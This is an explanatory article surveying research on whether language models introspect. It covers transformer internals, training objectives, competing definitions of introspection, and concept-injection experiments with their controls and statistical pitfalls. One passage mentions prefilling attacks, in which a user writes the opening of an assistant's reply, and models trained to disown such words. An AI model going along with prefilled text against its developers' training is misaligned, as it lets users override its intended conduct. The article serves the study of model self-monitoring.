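# Why language models might develop introspection without being trained for it

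## What is introspection in a language model, and why is its appearance a puzzle?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude compose their answers by repeating this step. A model introspects when it accurately reports one of its own internal states and that state causes the report by a route inside the model, without the model reading the answer off text it has already written. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) found signs of this ability in models from the AI company Anthropic. When Lindsey inserted an artificial pattern into their internal activity, the best of them detected and named it about one time in five, though nobody had trained them for the task. Researchers don't yet know where such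 an ability comes from. That question is only about function, and Lindsey's experiments didn't test whether a model that introspects in this sense also has experiences.

### How a transformer predicts the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that may have hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 96 of them in OpenAI's GPT-3. Each layer consists of an attention step, which carries information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token's vector separately. Each step computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and everything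 the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. It carries information between layers but does no processing of its own.

After the final layer, a matrix turns the vector at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called the softmax converts the logits into probabilities. The program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the draw is, rescales the logits after the layers have run, so the layers never receive its value.

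Because the layers add and do not overwrite, whatever one of them writes into the residual stream stays there until a later layer cancels it. A late layer can read what an early one computed. Attention gives similar access across the text. Each attention step contains several heads working in parallel, and a head at position *i* computes how relevant each position *j* up to and including its own is, turns those relevances into weights A(*i*,*j*) that sum to one, and adds a weighted mixture to the stream at *i*:

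head output at *i* = W_O · Σ_j A(*i*,*j*) · W_V · x_j

Training sets the matrices W_V and W_O, which determine what the head reads from x_j, the residual stream at position *j*, and how it writes that information. Halfway up the stack, x_j holds the word at *j* along with what the lower layers have computed there, such as what the word refers to or what is likely to follow. The network can therefore use these results at later tokens without computing them again. However, a head in layer 20 can read only what the layers beneath it wrote at earlier positions, and the results of the topmost layers return to the bottom of the stack only as a sampled token.

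Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) observed this backward look in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They kept a text fixed, disturbed the residual stream at one of ten marked positions, and asked the model which one. They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not rely on anything it had already written. One or two attention heads in a later layer guided the choice by attending from the end of the prompt to the token just after the disturbed one.

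### What each stage of training optimises

Training sets the numbers in all these matrices over several stages. The report on *Olmo 3* (2025), a family of open models, lists a typical order: pretraining, two shorter stages that continue it, then supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. It adjusts the model's weights to lower the average of −log p(next token) over existing text. This quantity is small when the model gave high probability to the token that came next. The resulting base model continues documents but has no consistent way of answering questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same formula to the assistant's replies in example conversations, so the model learns to imitate them.

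Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred (y⁺) and one rejected (y⁻). It lowers

−log σ( β · [ log p(y⁺)/p_ref(y⁺) − log p(y⁻)/p_ref(y⁻) ] )

where p_ref is the probability under a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, β is a constant and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the preferred reply gains probability relative to the rejected one. SFT gives the model only things to imitate, whereas DPO also gives it things to move away from. In reinforcement learning the model writes replies itself, a scoring procedure assigns each a reward, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. One variant, which *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes, takes its rewards from prompts whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems.

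All four objectives act on tokens. None of them contains a term that compares a statement about an internal state with the state.

### Four criteria, and an example that fails each

Lindsey says that a model shows introspective awareness when its description of its own internal state meets four criteria. One is accuracy, which a model fails if it claims knowledge it lacks or misdescribes how it does arithmetic.

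It must also be grounded, meaning that a different state would have produced a different description. A model may correctly call itself a transformer-based language model because it learned the phrase in training, without examining its architecture.

Internality concerns whether a state causes the model's report through internal processing or through text the model has already written. Suppose researchers steer a model so that it keeps returning to one subject. After a few sentences, it may correctly remark that it seems obsessed. The steering caused this remark through the sentences the model had written, and any other reader of those sentences could have said the same.

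The last criterion is metacognitive representation, by which Lindsey means that the model must internally represent the fact that it is in a particular state, before or during its report of that state. In Lindsey's example, an experimenter stimulates neurons that favour the word "love" and asks the model what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes it add "love". The report is accurate, depends on the model's internal state, and does not rely on earlier output. But the model could produce it without having represented, before the last word, the fact that a thought about love was present.

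That registration is hard to observe, and Lindsey does not claim to have observed it. The indirect method is to ask the model whether it notices anything unexpected. A "yes" cannot be a direct translation of the stimulated word, since that word is not "yes". Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, think this is not enough to show introspection. Every computation in a language model runs on hidden states, they point out, so reading them is not sufficient. A model also reads its hidden states when it classifies the sentiment of a film review, and nobody calls that introspection. They also imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length of a vector passes a threshold. Such a rule would detect interventions reliably and through a direct causal path, without representing the state as a state. Zou and colleagues disagree. They count detecting an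 internal change as introspective access so long as the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation.

The threshold rule matters for explaining how introspection arises because training could produce a mechanism that simple far more easily than a general ability to inspect one's own thoughts. The simpler the mechanism turns out to be, the less there is to explain. Accuracy, grounding and internality are enough to define what has to be explained, while the fourth criterion depends on evidence about circuits.

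### Rival definitions

Much of the dispute over definitions concerns a simple experiment. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini models to judge whether their own sampling temperature was high or low. The models' layers never receive that value, so the only clue is the text the model has produced. On Comșa and Shanahan's "lightweight" definition, a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and is causally linked to it, by whatever route, so a correct inference from the text can qualify. They side with philosophers who think that people learn about their own minds much as they learn about other people's, by interpreting behaviour.

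Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) give a counterexample in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. Someone takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the reading when they wake up. The person can now accurately report a fever, and the fever caused the report, but this is not introspection. The paper therefore requires privileged access, meaning that the process must yield information about internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

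They then reran the temperature exercise on four models from OpenAI and Google, asking for factual, plain or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns and murlocs (creatures from a video game). Models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the actual setting. A model also judged its own temperature no better than other models judged it. This is good evidence that the reports followed the style of the sentence. It also shows that a model can satisfy the lightweight definition with ordinary reading skill alone, which makes the definition a poor guide to where introspection comes from.

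*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) defines the requirement in a way that experimenters can apply. A model has strict privileged access to a quantity if it can reliably recover the quantity because its internal states encode it, but an observer who has only the model's input and output texts cannot. The paper compares this to hunger, which a person knows about directly but others must infer from the person's expression or words.

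Kammerer and Frankish (2023), in *What forms could introspective systems take?*, define introspection differently, as a process by which a system represents its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour. An example is a person who notices a strong temptation to start an argument and leaves the room. Scientists studying scans of their own brains would not count as introspecting, because with present technology the results would usually come too late to guide behaviour. Kammerer and Frankish keep the definition broad to avoid building human peculiarities into the study of animals and machines. Stoljar, in *How Not to Identify a Research Program Concerning Introspection*, objects that it is too general to mark out a field of research. Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, argues that it does not distinguish introspection from the self-regulation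 found in all sorts of complex systems, and that language models also lack the persistent subject that self-knowledge requires.

Zakharova's complaint about breadth seems right if the aim is to define introspection. But the broad notion is worth keeping under the name "self-monitoring", meaning any internal process that tracks a model's own state and affects what it does next, whether or not the model reports it. Training strengthens or weakens a process according to its effect on the output, so it could strengthen self-monitoring long before anyone asked the model about itself.

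Self-modelling, by contrast, means predicting or describing one's own behaviour. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav et al., 2026) makes roughly this distinction when it separates "policy introspection", which concerns what a model will output in a given situation, from "mechanistic introspection", which can also concern its parameters and internal activations. Asking a model for the fifth word of an answer it has not yet written tests policy introspection. Lindsey prefers not to call this introspection, because it concerns facts about the model rather than its present states. A person can know that they snore without having noticed themselves doing it, and a model may likewise have stored a true description of its habits. Explaining how the model acquired that description is a different task from explaining how it detects a state it is in now.

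### Why imitation does not explain it

The diaries, novels and interviews in a language model's training text are full of human introspection, and they supply what Lindsey calls a playbook for acting like an introspective agent. Comșa and Shanahan give an example. They asked Gemini for a short poem about elephants and an account of its creative process. The last of the six steps it listed was reading the poem aloud several times, which a human poet might well have done but Gemini has no means of doing.

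Pretraining teaches a model to predict what people wrote. If a sentence in a memoir begins "Waiting outside the office, I felt", the model lowers its loss by predicting the author's next words, which depend on how nervous the author was that morning. The model's own activations help only insofar as they carry information about the author, and matching the report to the model's own state does not in itself lower the loss. Supervised fine-tuning works the same way, except that the model imitates example replies. If those replies deny having inner states, the model learns to produce denials, whether or not they are true. Imitation can therefore teach a model how introspective reports sound and when people make them, but it doesn't directly teach the model to make true reports about itself.

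In concept injection, Lindsey's main technique, the experimenter adds to the residual stream a vector that represents a known concept, such as bread, and asks the model whether it detects an injected thought. Naming the concept is less surprising than detecting the injection. Macar and colleagues (2026) observe in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that a model with a "bread" direction added in a late layer can be expected to output "bread". To detect the injection, the network must also register that its state does not fit the context and use that to answer. Lindsey notes that the models never encountered concept injection in training and concludes that the mechanism must have developed for some other purpose.

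That conclusion is a little hasty, because a mechanism might also have had no purpose. The phrase "never met it in training" can mean several things.

In the narrowest sense, "without being trained for it" means that the model was never asked about injected thoughts during training and scored on whether its answer matched a real injection. This is a weak kind of novelty, since language models routinely answer unfamiliar questions. Recent training data may even include papers describing the experiment, which could teach a model what a good answer looks like but not whether an injection has taken place on a given trial.

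A stronger claim is that the model never encountered this kind of disturbance in training. During ordinary training, the residual stream contains only what the tokens and layers put there, and nobody adds a vector from outside. The model therefore had no examples from which to learn to detect injections specifically. It could have learned to detect odd internal states, though, because odd text produces them. Singh and colleagues found that open models often mistook a state produced by a misleading prompt for an injected one, as one would expect if the models had learned to detect oddity in general.

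Some training tasks may have called for self-monitoring, even though none involved injection. Lindsey mentions prefilling, where a user writes the opening of the assistant's reply. Anthropic trains its models to resist this, and a model could do so by comparing the prefilled words with what it had been about to say. Introspection would be strange if no training task had called for self-monitoring, so the size of the puzzle depends on how much of ordinary training did. We can't determine that from the absence of injection alone.

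### Three candidate explanations

One possibility is that self-monitoring lowered the loss or raised the reward during pretraining or post-training, so training strengthened it. Self-monitoring could help a model detect prefills. It could also help the model track how likely each token was given the preceding text, if the network does this by using its own earlier predictions. On this account, the ability should appear at the training stage that selects for it, and it should work better on tasks where it is useful.

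Another explanation is that training strengthened some computation for a different job, and the new test happens to trigger it. Lindsey suggests that the ability to report "thoughts" may have developed from modelling the minds of characters in a text, since a model that can represent what a character is thinking can better predict what the character will say. If the ability is a by-product of this kind, the circuit should have an everyday task unrelated to the model's own states, and it should make mistakes that fit that task.

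These two accounts are harder to distinguish than they look, because a circuit that responds to surprising words could fit either one. If the circuit compares each word with the prediction the network made one position earlier, it already monitors the model's own state, and training selected it for doing so. If it instead works out from the text alone how odd each word is, and an injected vector just happens to activate it, then training did not select for self-monitoring. Both circuits would lower the loss in the same way, so we could tell them apart only by looking inside the network or by running an experiment that changes the earlier prediction without changing the text.

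The remaining candidate is the architecture. Even before training, a transformer's residual stream preserves what earlier layers wrote, and attention can fetch it from earlier positions. Perhaps the information about a model's state was always available, and a report needs only a thin connection between that information and the words for it. If so, the ability should need little training to bring out and should not depend much on what the training was about. But architecture cannot be the full explanation, because a network with random weights has the same channels and reports nothing. Something has to connect those channels to a truthful "yes" or "no". Macar and colleagues found that reliable detection appeared only with post-training, and they traced it to training that contrasts preferred replies with rejected ones, as DPO does. They did not identify how such training produces the ability.

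## What can models report about their own states without having been trained to?

Any explanation of where introspection comes from has to fit what models can do. Most of the evidence about that comes from concept injection, in which an experimenter adds a vector for a concept, such as "bread", to a model's activations. Nobody can ordinarily verify a model's claim that it is thinking about bread, because nobody knows what its activations should contain. Injecting the vector makes the claim easier to check because the experimenter then knows at least part of the right answer.

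### How concept injection works

The experimenter first needs a vector that stands for the concept. Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded the residual stream at one layer, on the last token before the reply. Much of what this vector holds has nothing to do with bread, such as the fact that a reply is about to begin. Lindsey therefore took the same reading for 100 other words and subtracted their average:

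v_bread = h("Tell me about bread") − mean over *w* of h("Tell me about *w*")

Lindsey made 50 vectors this way, for words such as "dust" and "amphitheaters". Some other examples used a pair of matched prompts. For instance, subtracting the activations for ordinary text from those for the same kind of text in capitals gives an "all caps" vector.

The model then reads a prompt in which a researcher claims to be able to inject "thoughts" into its mind and promises to do so on half of the trials. The researcher asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. From just before this question until the end of the model's answer, the experimenter's program changes the residual stream at the chosen layer from h to

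h + α · v_bread

where α is the injection strength. On control trials it adds nothing. Lindsey tried strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 at layers spread over the depth of the network, with 50 trials for each combination.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought, and named the right concept or a closely related one. It also had to report the detection before mentioning the concept, to meet the internality criterion.

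### Injected thoughts in Claude models

Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released in August 2025, succeeded on about 20% of trials at its best setting, strength 2 at a layer about two thirds of the way up. None of the released Claude models claimed to detect anything in 100 control trials. With 50 trials, the 20% could easily be ten points too high or too low, and picking the best of many settings tends to inflate it. But a model that raises no false alarms in 100 trials would hardly succeed ten times in 50 by chance.

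When Lindsey injected the "all caps" vector, Opus 4.1 reported a thought related to loudness or shouting and called it overly intense. Lindsey warns that the experiment can't test such embellishments, and that only the detection and the naming count as evidence.

The model failed in several ways. At low strengths it usually denied that anything had been injected. Sometimes it denied the injection even though the concept was clearly influencing its answer, as in "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." With injections in later layers, it could notice the concept only after using the word in its answer. At high strengths the concept dominated the response. A model with a strong "vegetables" injection said that "fruits and vegetables are good for me", and stronger injections produced garbled text.

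Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", though it had some success with every category of word. Random vectors worked much less well. The model detected none until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and only 9 in 100 at that length. This counts against the threshold rule that Singh and colleagues imagined, because a rule based on length alone would treat all directions alike. But the direction need not have an obvious meaning. Subtracting a concept vector at strength 4 worked about as well as adding one, and the words the model then produced, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no pattern.

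The explanation in the prompt helped a great deal. Without it, Lindsey also asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual. Injecting a concept raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had detected the concept.

Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) and Opus 4.1, the most capable of the nine released models, did best, which suggests that introspection improves with capability. But among the other seven, success had little to do with capability, so the evidence for a link rests largely on two closely related models. Anthropic's models also differ in many ways, and Lindsey could not say which difference mattered. The base models Lindsey tested often claimed injections that had not happened, and none scored above its own false-alarm rate. All these tests predate Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the 20% is a poor guide to how well models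 do in late 2026.

### Thoughts, text and words the model did not choose

One worry is that an injected vector works like a hallucinated word, so that the model reports "bread" because it seems to have read that word. To test this, Lindsey showed the model a sentence such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly" and injected an unrelated concept only on the sentence's tokens. Lindsey asked the model either to repeat the sentence or to say what word it thought about while reading. A grader picked which of ten words was closest to the answer, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time.

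At moderate strengths Opus 4.1 could often do both, again most successfully at the layer two thirds of the way up. All nine models did well above chance. Lindsey does not find this very surprising. Attention heads can retrieve the words of the sentence from early layers and more abstract content from later ones, and the question determines which heads retrieve information. The experiment shows that the channels described in the previous section carry the information a report would need. It is weaker evidence about detection, because the prompt asks for a word and the injection supplies one. The result is also fragile, since removing the instruction to answer immediately made the Opus models much worse.

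Another experiment tested whether a model can tell its own words from words prefilled into its response, as happens in ordinary use. Lindsey asked the model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, prefilled the answer "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 normally called the answer an accident. When Lindsey had injected the "bread" vector on the tokens of the sentence, before the prefilled answer, the model called it an accident less often and sometimes invented a reason why bread had come to mind.

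Because the text was the same in every condition, a circuit that judged the word from the text alone would have given the same result each time. Injecting a vector for some other word had less effect, and so did injecting "bread" after the forced answer. The model must therefore have relied on something its network had computed before the word appeared, which is a useful form of self-monitoring. It is less clear what that something was. Lindsey describes it as a prior intention, but the injection may instead have changed how the network represented the sentence, making bread a natural association. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the strongest effect, and many of the other models showed a weaker one.

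The best layer for injection in this task was slightly more than halfway up the network. Injecting at the two-thirds layer, which had worked best in the other two tests, did not help. Lindsey takes this as a sign that introspection in these models consists of several mechanisms, each used in different contexts. If so, the mechanisms may also have different origins, and an explanation of why models disown prefilled words might not explain why they can detect injected thoughts.

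Lindsey's remaining experiment tested whether models can control their own states. Lindsey told the model to write a given sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums", then measured how closely the residual stream on the written tokens aligned with the vector for that word. In every model, the alignment was stronger after "think about" than after "don't think about", although the second instruction usually produced some alignment too. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as an instruction. Merely mentioning the word in positive or negative phrases, such as "there is no such thing as aquariums", had little or no effect.

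The difference was typically larger in earlier and less capable models. In Opus 4.1 the representation faded to its normal level by the last layer, but in the Claude 3 models (2024) it persisted through the last layer, as though the model were about to say the word. Lindsey acknowledges that none of this requires introspection. An instruction to talk about aquariums must also make the network represent aquariums, and the same mechanism could produce the effect here without anything in the network tracking that representation.

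### Detecting an injection without knowing what it was

Lindsey's score for injected thoughts combines detection with identification. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) separated the two in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. They repeated the experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B (2025) and Llama 3.1 405B (2024), with 821 concepts and tens of thousands of trials. They counted only coherent answers and answers that denied having thoughts at all.

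Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 4% to 54% of these answers and Llama in 4% to 32%. Neither model reported one in a few dozen control trials. They identified the injected concept much less often, at most 14% of the time for Qwen and 13% for Llama. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21%.

Qwen is biased toward the word "apple" even without an injection, giving it a probability of 97% when asked to name a word. Llama gives it only 0.01%, so the same bias can't explain Llama's "apple" guesses, and Lederman and Mahowald leave their cause open. The other wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is "content-agnostic", meaning that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. They compare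 this to the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson's account of people who notice a change in themselves and then make up a plausible story about it.

Wrong answers were unrelated to the injected concept almost by definition, because the grader had instructions to accept any concept with a similar meaning as correct, so "hamburger" would count for "food". That part of the evidence is therefore weaker than it looks. The number of wrong answers and how heavily they clustered on one word do support the conclusion.

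Three further experiments give better evidence that detection and identification are separate. In the first, Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's acknowledgement of the instructions, "Ok.", with the injected concept, such as "Bread." In Qwen, this raised correct identification by up to 18 percentage points and detection by up to 11. In the second, they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt. Qwen still detected injections about as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less often after injections in the middle and later layers. In the third, they measured how far into its answer Qwen named a concept. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words, while correct ones came after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and 43 for injections at layer 35. The model seems to detect something first and then guess, while the continuing injection gradually shifts its answer towards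 the right word.

Content-agnostic detection can still depend on the direction of the injected vector. Opus 4.1 detected concept vectors far more readily than random ones, and some concepts more readily than others. Similarly, a smoke alarm responds to some substances and not others without identifying what is burning. Content-agnostic detection leaves less to explain about how the ability arose, because training would only have had to produce a signal that something does not fit and a way for that signal to reach the answer, not an ability to identify the content of a thought.

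### Reports that bypass the state

A model can also identify its state correctly without introspecting. Morris and Plunkett (2025) point out in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* that an intervention can change a state and also cause a true report of it, without the state causing the report. For example, if researchers fine-tune a model to take risks and it then describes itself as risk-seeking, the training may have taught it the behaviour and the description separately. The same problem arises when a model names an injected concept, since injecting a "bread" vector makes the word "bread" more likely whether or not the model detects the injection.

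Detection seemed safer to Morris and Plunkett. An "all caps" vector is unrelated to the idea of injection, so it is hard to see how it could make a model claim an injection except through the disturbed state. Derek Shiller objected in a comment, with an analogy to a playwright who has bet that they can work the word "aardvark" into a play. If the play has a scene in which a surgeon stimulates a patient's brain and asks whether the patient notices anything, the patient can say yes and describe an aardvark. Similarly, an injected concept might incline the model to mention oceans, and "Yes, I detect an injected thought" is a convenient way to bring them up. Morris and Plunkett added a note to their post accepting that the detection test might not escape the problem.

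Lindsey tested whether a model says "yes" only so that it can talk about the injected concept. The new prompt told the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected no thought, so it could talk about the injected concept either way. Opus 4.1 still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials. Lederman and Mahowald's results also make this explanation unlikely for Qwen, which usually said "yes" and then talked about apples instead of the injected concept. Macar and colleagues traced how an injection leads to an answer inside an open model, and they also found the results hard to reconcile with this explanation. The answers could still bypass the model's state in some other way, but there is little reason to believe they do so in this one.

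### Does injection only push answers towards "yes"?

A "yes" could also come from a cruder kind of bypassing, in which a disturbed network says "yes" more often to every question. Lindsey had tested this by injecting concepts while asking Opus 4.1 twenty questions whose correct answer was no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The model did not say "yes" more often.

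The physicist Victor Godet thought this check was too weak. For the forum post *Introspection or confusion?*, Godet injected vectors into Mistral Small, a 22-billion-parameter model from 2024, and smaller Qwen and Llama models. Godet recorded their answers and measured the difference between the logits of "yes" and "no". Injection raised this difference for the question about injected thoughts, but also for the question whether 1 + 1 = 3, in much the same pattern across layers and strengths. At some strengths the model said "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second, but only because the difference was already higher for the first question before injection.

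Logits are preferable because the same shift in them can change the probability of "yes" by very different amounts. The probability of "yes" relative to "no" is σ(d), where d is the difference between the two logits. Suppose an injection adds 3 to d on every question. If d starts at −2, the probability of "yes" goes from 12% to 73%. If it starts at −10, the probability goes from 0.005% to 0.09%, and the experimenter sees only "no". A control question that is too easy can therefore hide a bias toward "yes" as large as the supposed detection.

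Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found such a bias in Llama 3.1 8B (2024). After they corrected for the model's usual preference for "no", strong injections at the lowest layer gave a detection accuracy of 97%. But these injections shifted the logit difference by almost the same amount on the detection question (3.19) as on factual questions whose answer was no (3.22). Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999 and differed by about a hundredth of a logit on average. The bias therefore explains the model's apparent detection on this test without any introspection.

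Results in other models are less consistent. The undated post *Introspection or entropy?* compares the same two kinds of question in 14 open models. The average advantage for the detection question was close to zero, at 0.01 logits, but it was about +4 in a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and −3 in one with 32 billion. The post suggests that injection makes models less certain, rather than biasing them towards "yes". Answers that began as a strong "no" moved furthest towards "yes", while in several models the answer to an obvious "yes" question, such as whether the Earth is round, moved towards "no".

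A detection question and a factual question rarely start with the same logit difference. If the shift caused by injection depends on that starting difference, injection would shift the two questions by different amounts even in a model that detects nothing. Subtracting one shift from the other could then produce false evidence of detection or hide real detection. A fair comparison needs control questions that the model answers with the same confidence as the detection question.

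The same post also injected one concept and asked about another, for example "oceans" with a question about masquerades. None of the 14 models moved significantly further towards "yes" when the question named the injected concept. This is evidence that the models can't identify which concept was injected. The post takes it as evidence against introspection, but a detector that responds to an injection regardless of its content would give the same result, so the test can't distinguish such a detector from a general loss of confidence.

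For the largest open models, Lederman and Mahowald provide stronger evidence against a general bias. They put Lindsey's twenty questions to Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 750 injections for each question. Among the questions a model normally answered with "no", only one per model showed a marked rise in "yes" answers. Qwen said 23% of the time that it had a special interest in fruits, and Llama said 11% of the time that snakes have eyelids. They also applied the network's final readout to its intermediate layers, a technique called the logit lens, to see which answer was favoured partway through the computation. On the factual questions, injection mostly left the balance between "yes" and "no" unchanged or moved it towards "no". On the detection question, injection moved the balance strongly towards "yes", even in trials where the model went on to deny the injection. Theia Vogel, who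 writes as vgel, had earlier reported in *Small Models Can Introspect, Too* that a 32-billion-parameter open model showed signs of detection in its logits but not in its answers, and *Latent Introspection* (2026) developed that finding.

Those controls rule out a bias on all questions, but not one specific to questions where a researcher announces a strange intervention and asks whether it has worked. So Lederman and Mahowald kept the format and changed the claim. At one of the layers where detection worked well, Qwen with a thought injected said it could feel hands 29% of the time. Asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind, it said yes 16% of the time. Both rates were lower than the rate for injected thoughts at the same layers, so some detection remains after subtracting the effect of the format, but much of the raw rate disappears.

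Lederman and Mahowald also showed Qwen a transcript and asked whether a *different* model had received an injection. At many layers, Qwen said yes about as often as it did about itself, although it had no evidence either way. At some early layers, it said yes much more often about itself. In an earlier version of the paper, they took this as a sign that Qwen had direct access to its own states, but they later withdrew that reading. When they asked Qwen about itself in a prompt as long as the one with the transcript, its detection rate fell too, so prompt length could explain the difference.

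### Finding the disturbed sentence

A better way to avoid the bias toward answering "yes" is to ask a question that "yes" does not answer. In the post *Introspection via localization*, Godet listed five sentences, injected a concept on the tokens of one, and made the model begin its reply by saying that it had detected a thought in "sentence number", so that the next token was its choice. Godet then repeated the injection on each of the other sentences, so a preference for a particular sentence or number could not raise the model's accuracy. Gemma 3 27B (2025) chose correctly in 98% of 50 predictions at its best layer, where chance is 20%. Across models of different sizes, accuracy rose above chance at around one billion parameters and improved steadily with size.

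Hahami and colleagues injected a vector into one of ten sentences, and Llama 3.1 8B identified the right sentence up to 88% of the time, even though its yes-or-no answers had shown only bias. When they injected two sentences at different strengths, it picked the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Both abilities depended on injecting in the first few layers and disappeared when the injection was made in later ones. The injected vectors were large. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) estimates that the one behind the 88% result was about twice as long as the residual stream it was added to.

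These results show that the location of the disturbance affects the model's answer, but not whether the model recognises it as a disturbance. When Godet asked which sentence the model preferred, accuracy fell to chance, so the injection does not simply mark a sentence as the answer to any question. But when a reader of the post asked Qwen2.5 14B (2024) which sentence was more abstract, the model picked the injected sentence at least as reliably as it did when asked the original question. Many of the vectors came from pairs such as "dog" and "animal", so they may well have made the model represent the sentence as more abstract. Godet took this result as further evidence of introspection. It seems to me a reason for caution, because a model can pick the more abstract sentence just by using its representation of what the sentences mean, as it does when it judges a film review.

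Zou and colleagues narrowed the possible explanations with models from 2024 and 2025. Random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors left accuracy below chance, contrary to what Godet had expected, so the size of the disturbance is not enough to explain the models' success. Writing the concept word into the text without an injection did not work either. Performance also depended heavily on the labels for the possible answers and their order. In Llama 3.1 8B it ranged from 27% to 72%, even though Zou and colleagues had selected the concepts that the model located best. Their controls don't settle whether the model treats the disturbance as something that happened to it or as an odd feature of the sentence. Singh and colleagues found the same ambiguity when open models mistook odd prompts for injections.

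Godet, who had been sceptical, came to think that small models can introspect but struggle to put it into words. That would explain why Llama 3.1 8B can find a disturbed sentence but gives no sign of detection when asked directly. It would also mean that small models already have the ability, even if the tendency to report it first appears in large ones. Alternatively, the two tests may measure different things. Small models succeed when the injection comes early in the network and covers one sentence, which attention must then single out from the others. Opus 4.1 did best when the injection came two thirds of the way through the network and continued throughout its answer, and it had to judge that something was wrong without an undisturbed sentence for comparison.

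## How do abilities arise that nobody trained for?

The title of Lindsey's paper calls introspective awareness "emergent". Researchers had already argued for several years about that word, which they applied to abilities, such as arithmetic, that appeared in large models without anyone training for them. The argument matters for introspection because an ability can seem to appear suddenly for different reasons. The network may have acquired a new mechanism, one training run may have been luckier than another, or the test may give no credit for partial progress.

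### Abilities that appear with size

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives the definition that most later work uses. It calls an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. The average loss in predicting text falls smoothly as developers add parameters, data and computation, but scores on particular tasks sometimes stay at chance over most of that range and then rise.

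In one example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication problems, even with several orders of magnitude more training computation. The score rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. For three-digit addition, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports an accuracy of 1% with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion.

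Another case comes closer to introspection. Researchers had Anthropic models propose an answer to a question and then estimate the probability that it was true. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was the only one for which this worked better than comparing the probabilities of the possible answers.

Wei and colleagues thought that the model size at which an ability appears can vary. Google's PaLM, with 62 billion parameters, did better than chance on 14 tasks where the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 did not, perhaps because PaLM had better training data. They said they had few explanations for why abilities emerge. A problem that takes several steps in sequence might need a network with enough layers to carry them out, and a test of knowledge might need enough parameters to store the facts, but neither idea explains every ability they listed.

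### Smooth progress and all-or-nothing scores

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is ten tokens long, and a model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others. If the scorer accepts only a perfect answer, the model's expected score is

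p¹⁰

When the per-token accuracy *p* is 0.80, the score is about 11%. It rises to 35% at 0.90 and 60% at 0.95. Each step halves the error rate per token, but the score goes from near failure to more than half. A model with *p* = 0.50 would score 0.1%, which would probably show up as zero on a test with a few hundred problems.

Real tokens are not independent, but GPT-3's answers roughly matched this calculation. Schaeffer and colleagues gave models of the GPT-3 family two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems. Accuracy jumped with model size when the answers were long. When they instead counted the wrong tokens in the same answers, the improvement was smooth. They also enlarged the test set and found that even the small models sometimes got a whole answer right.

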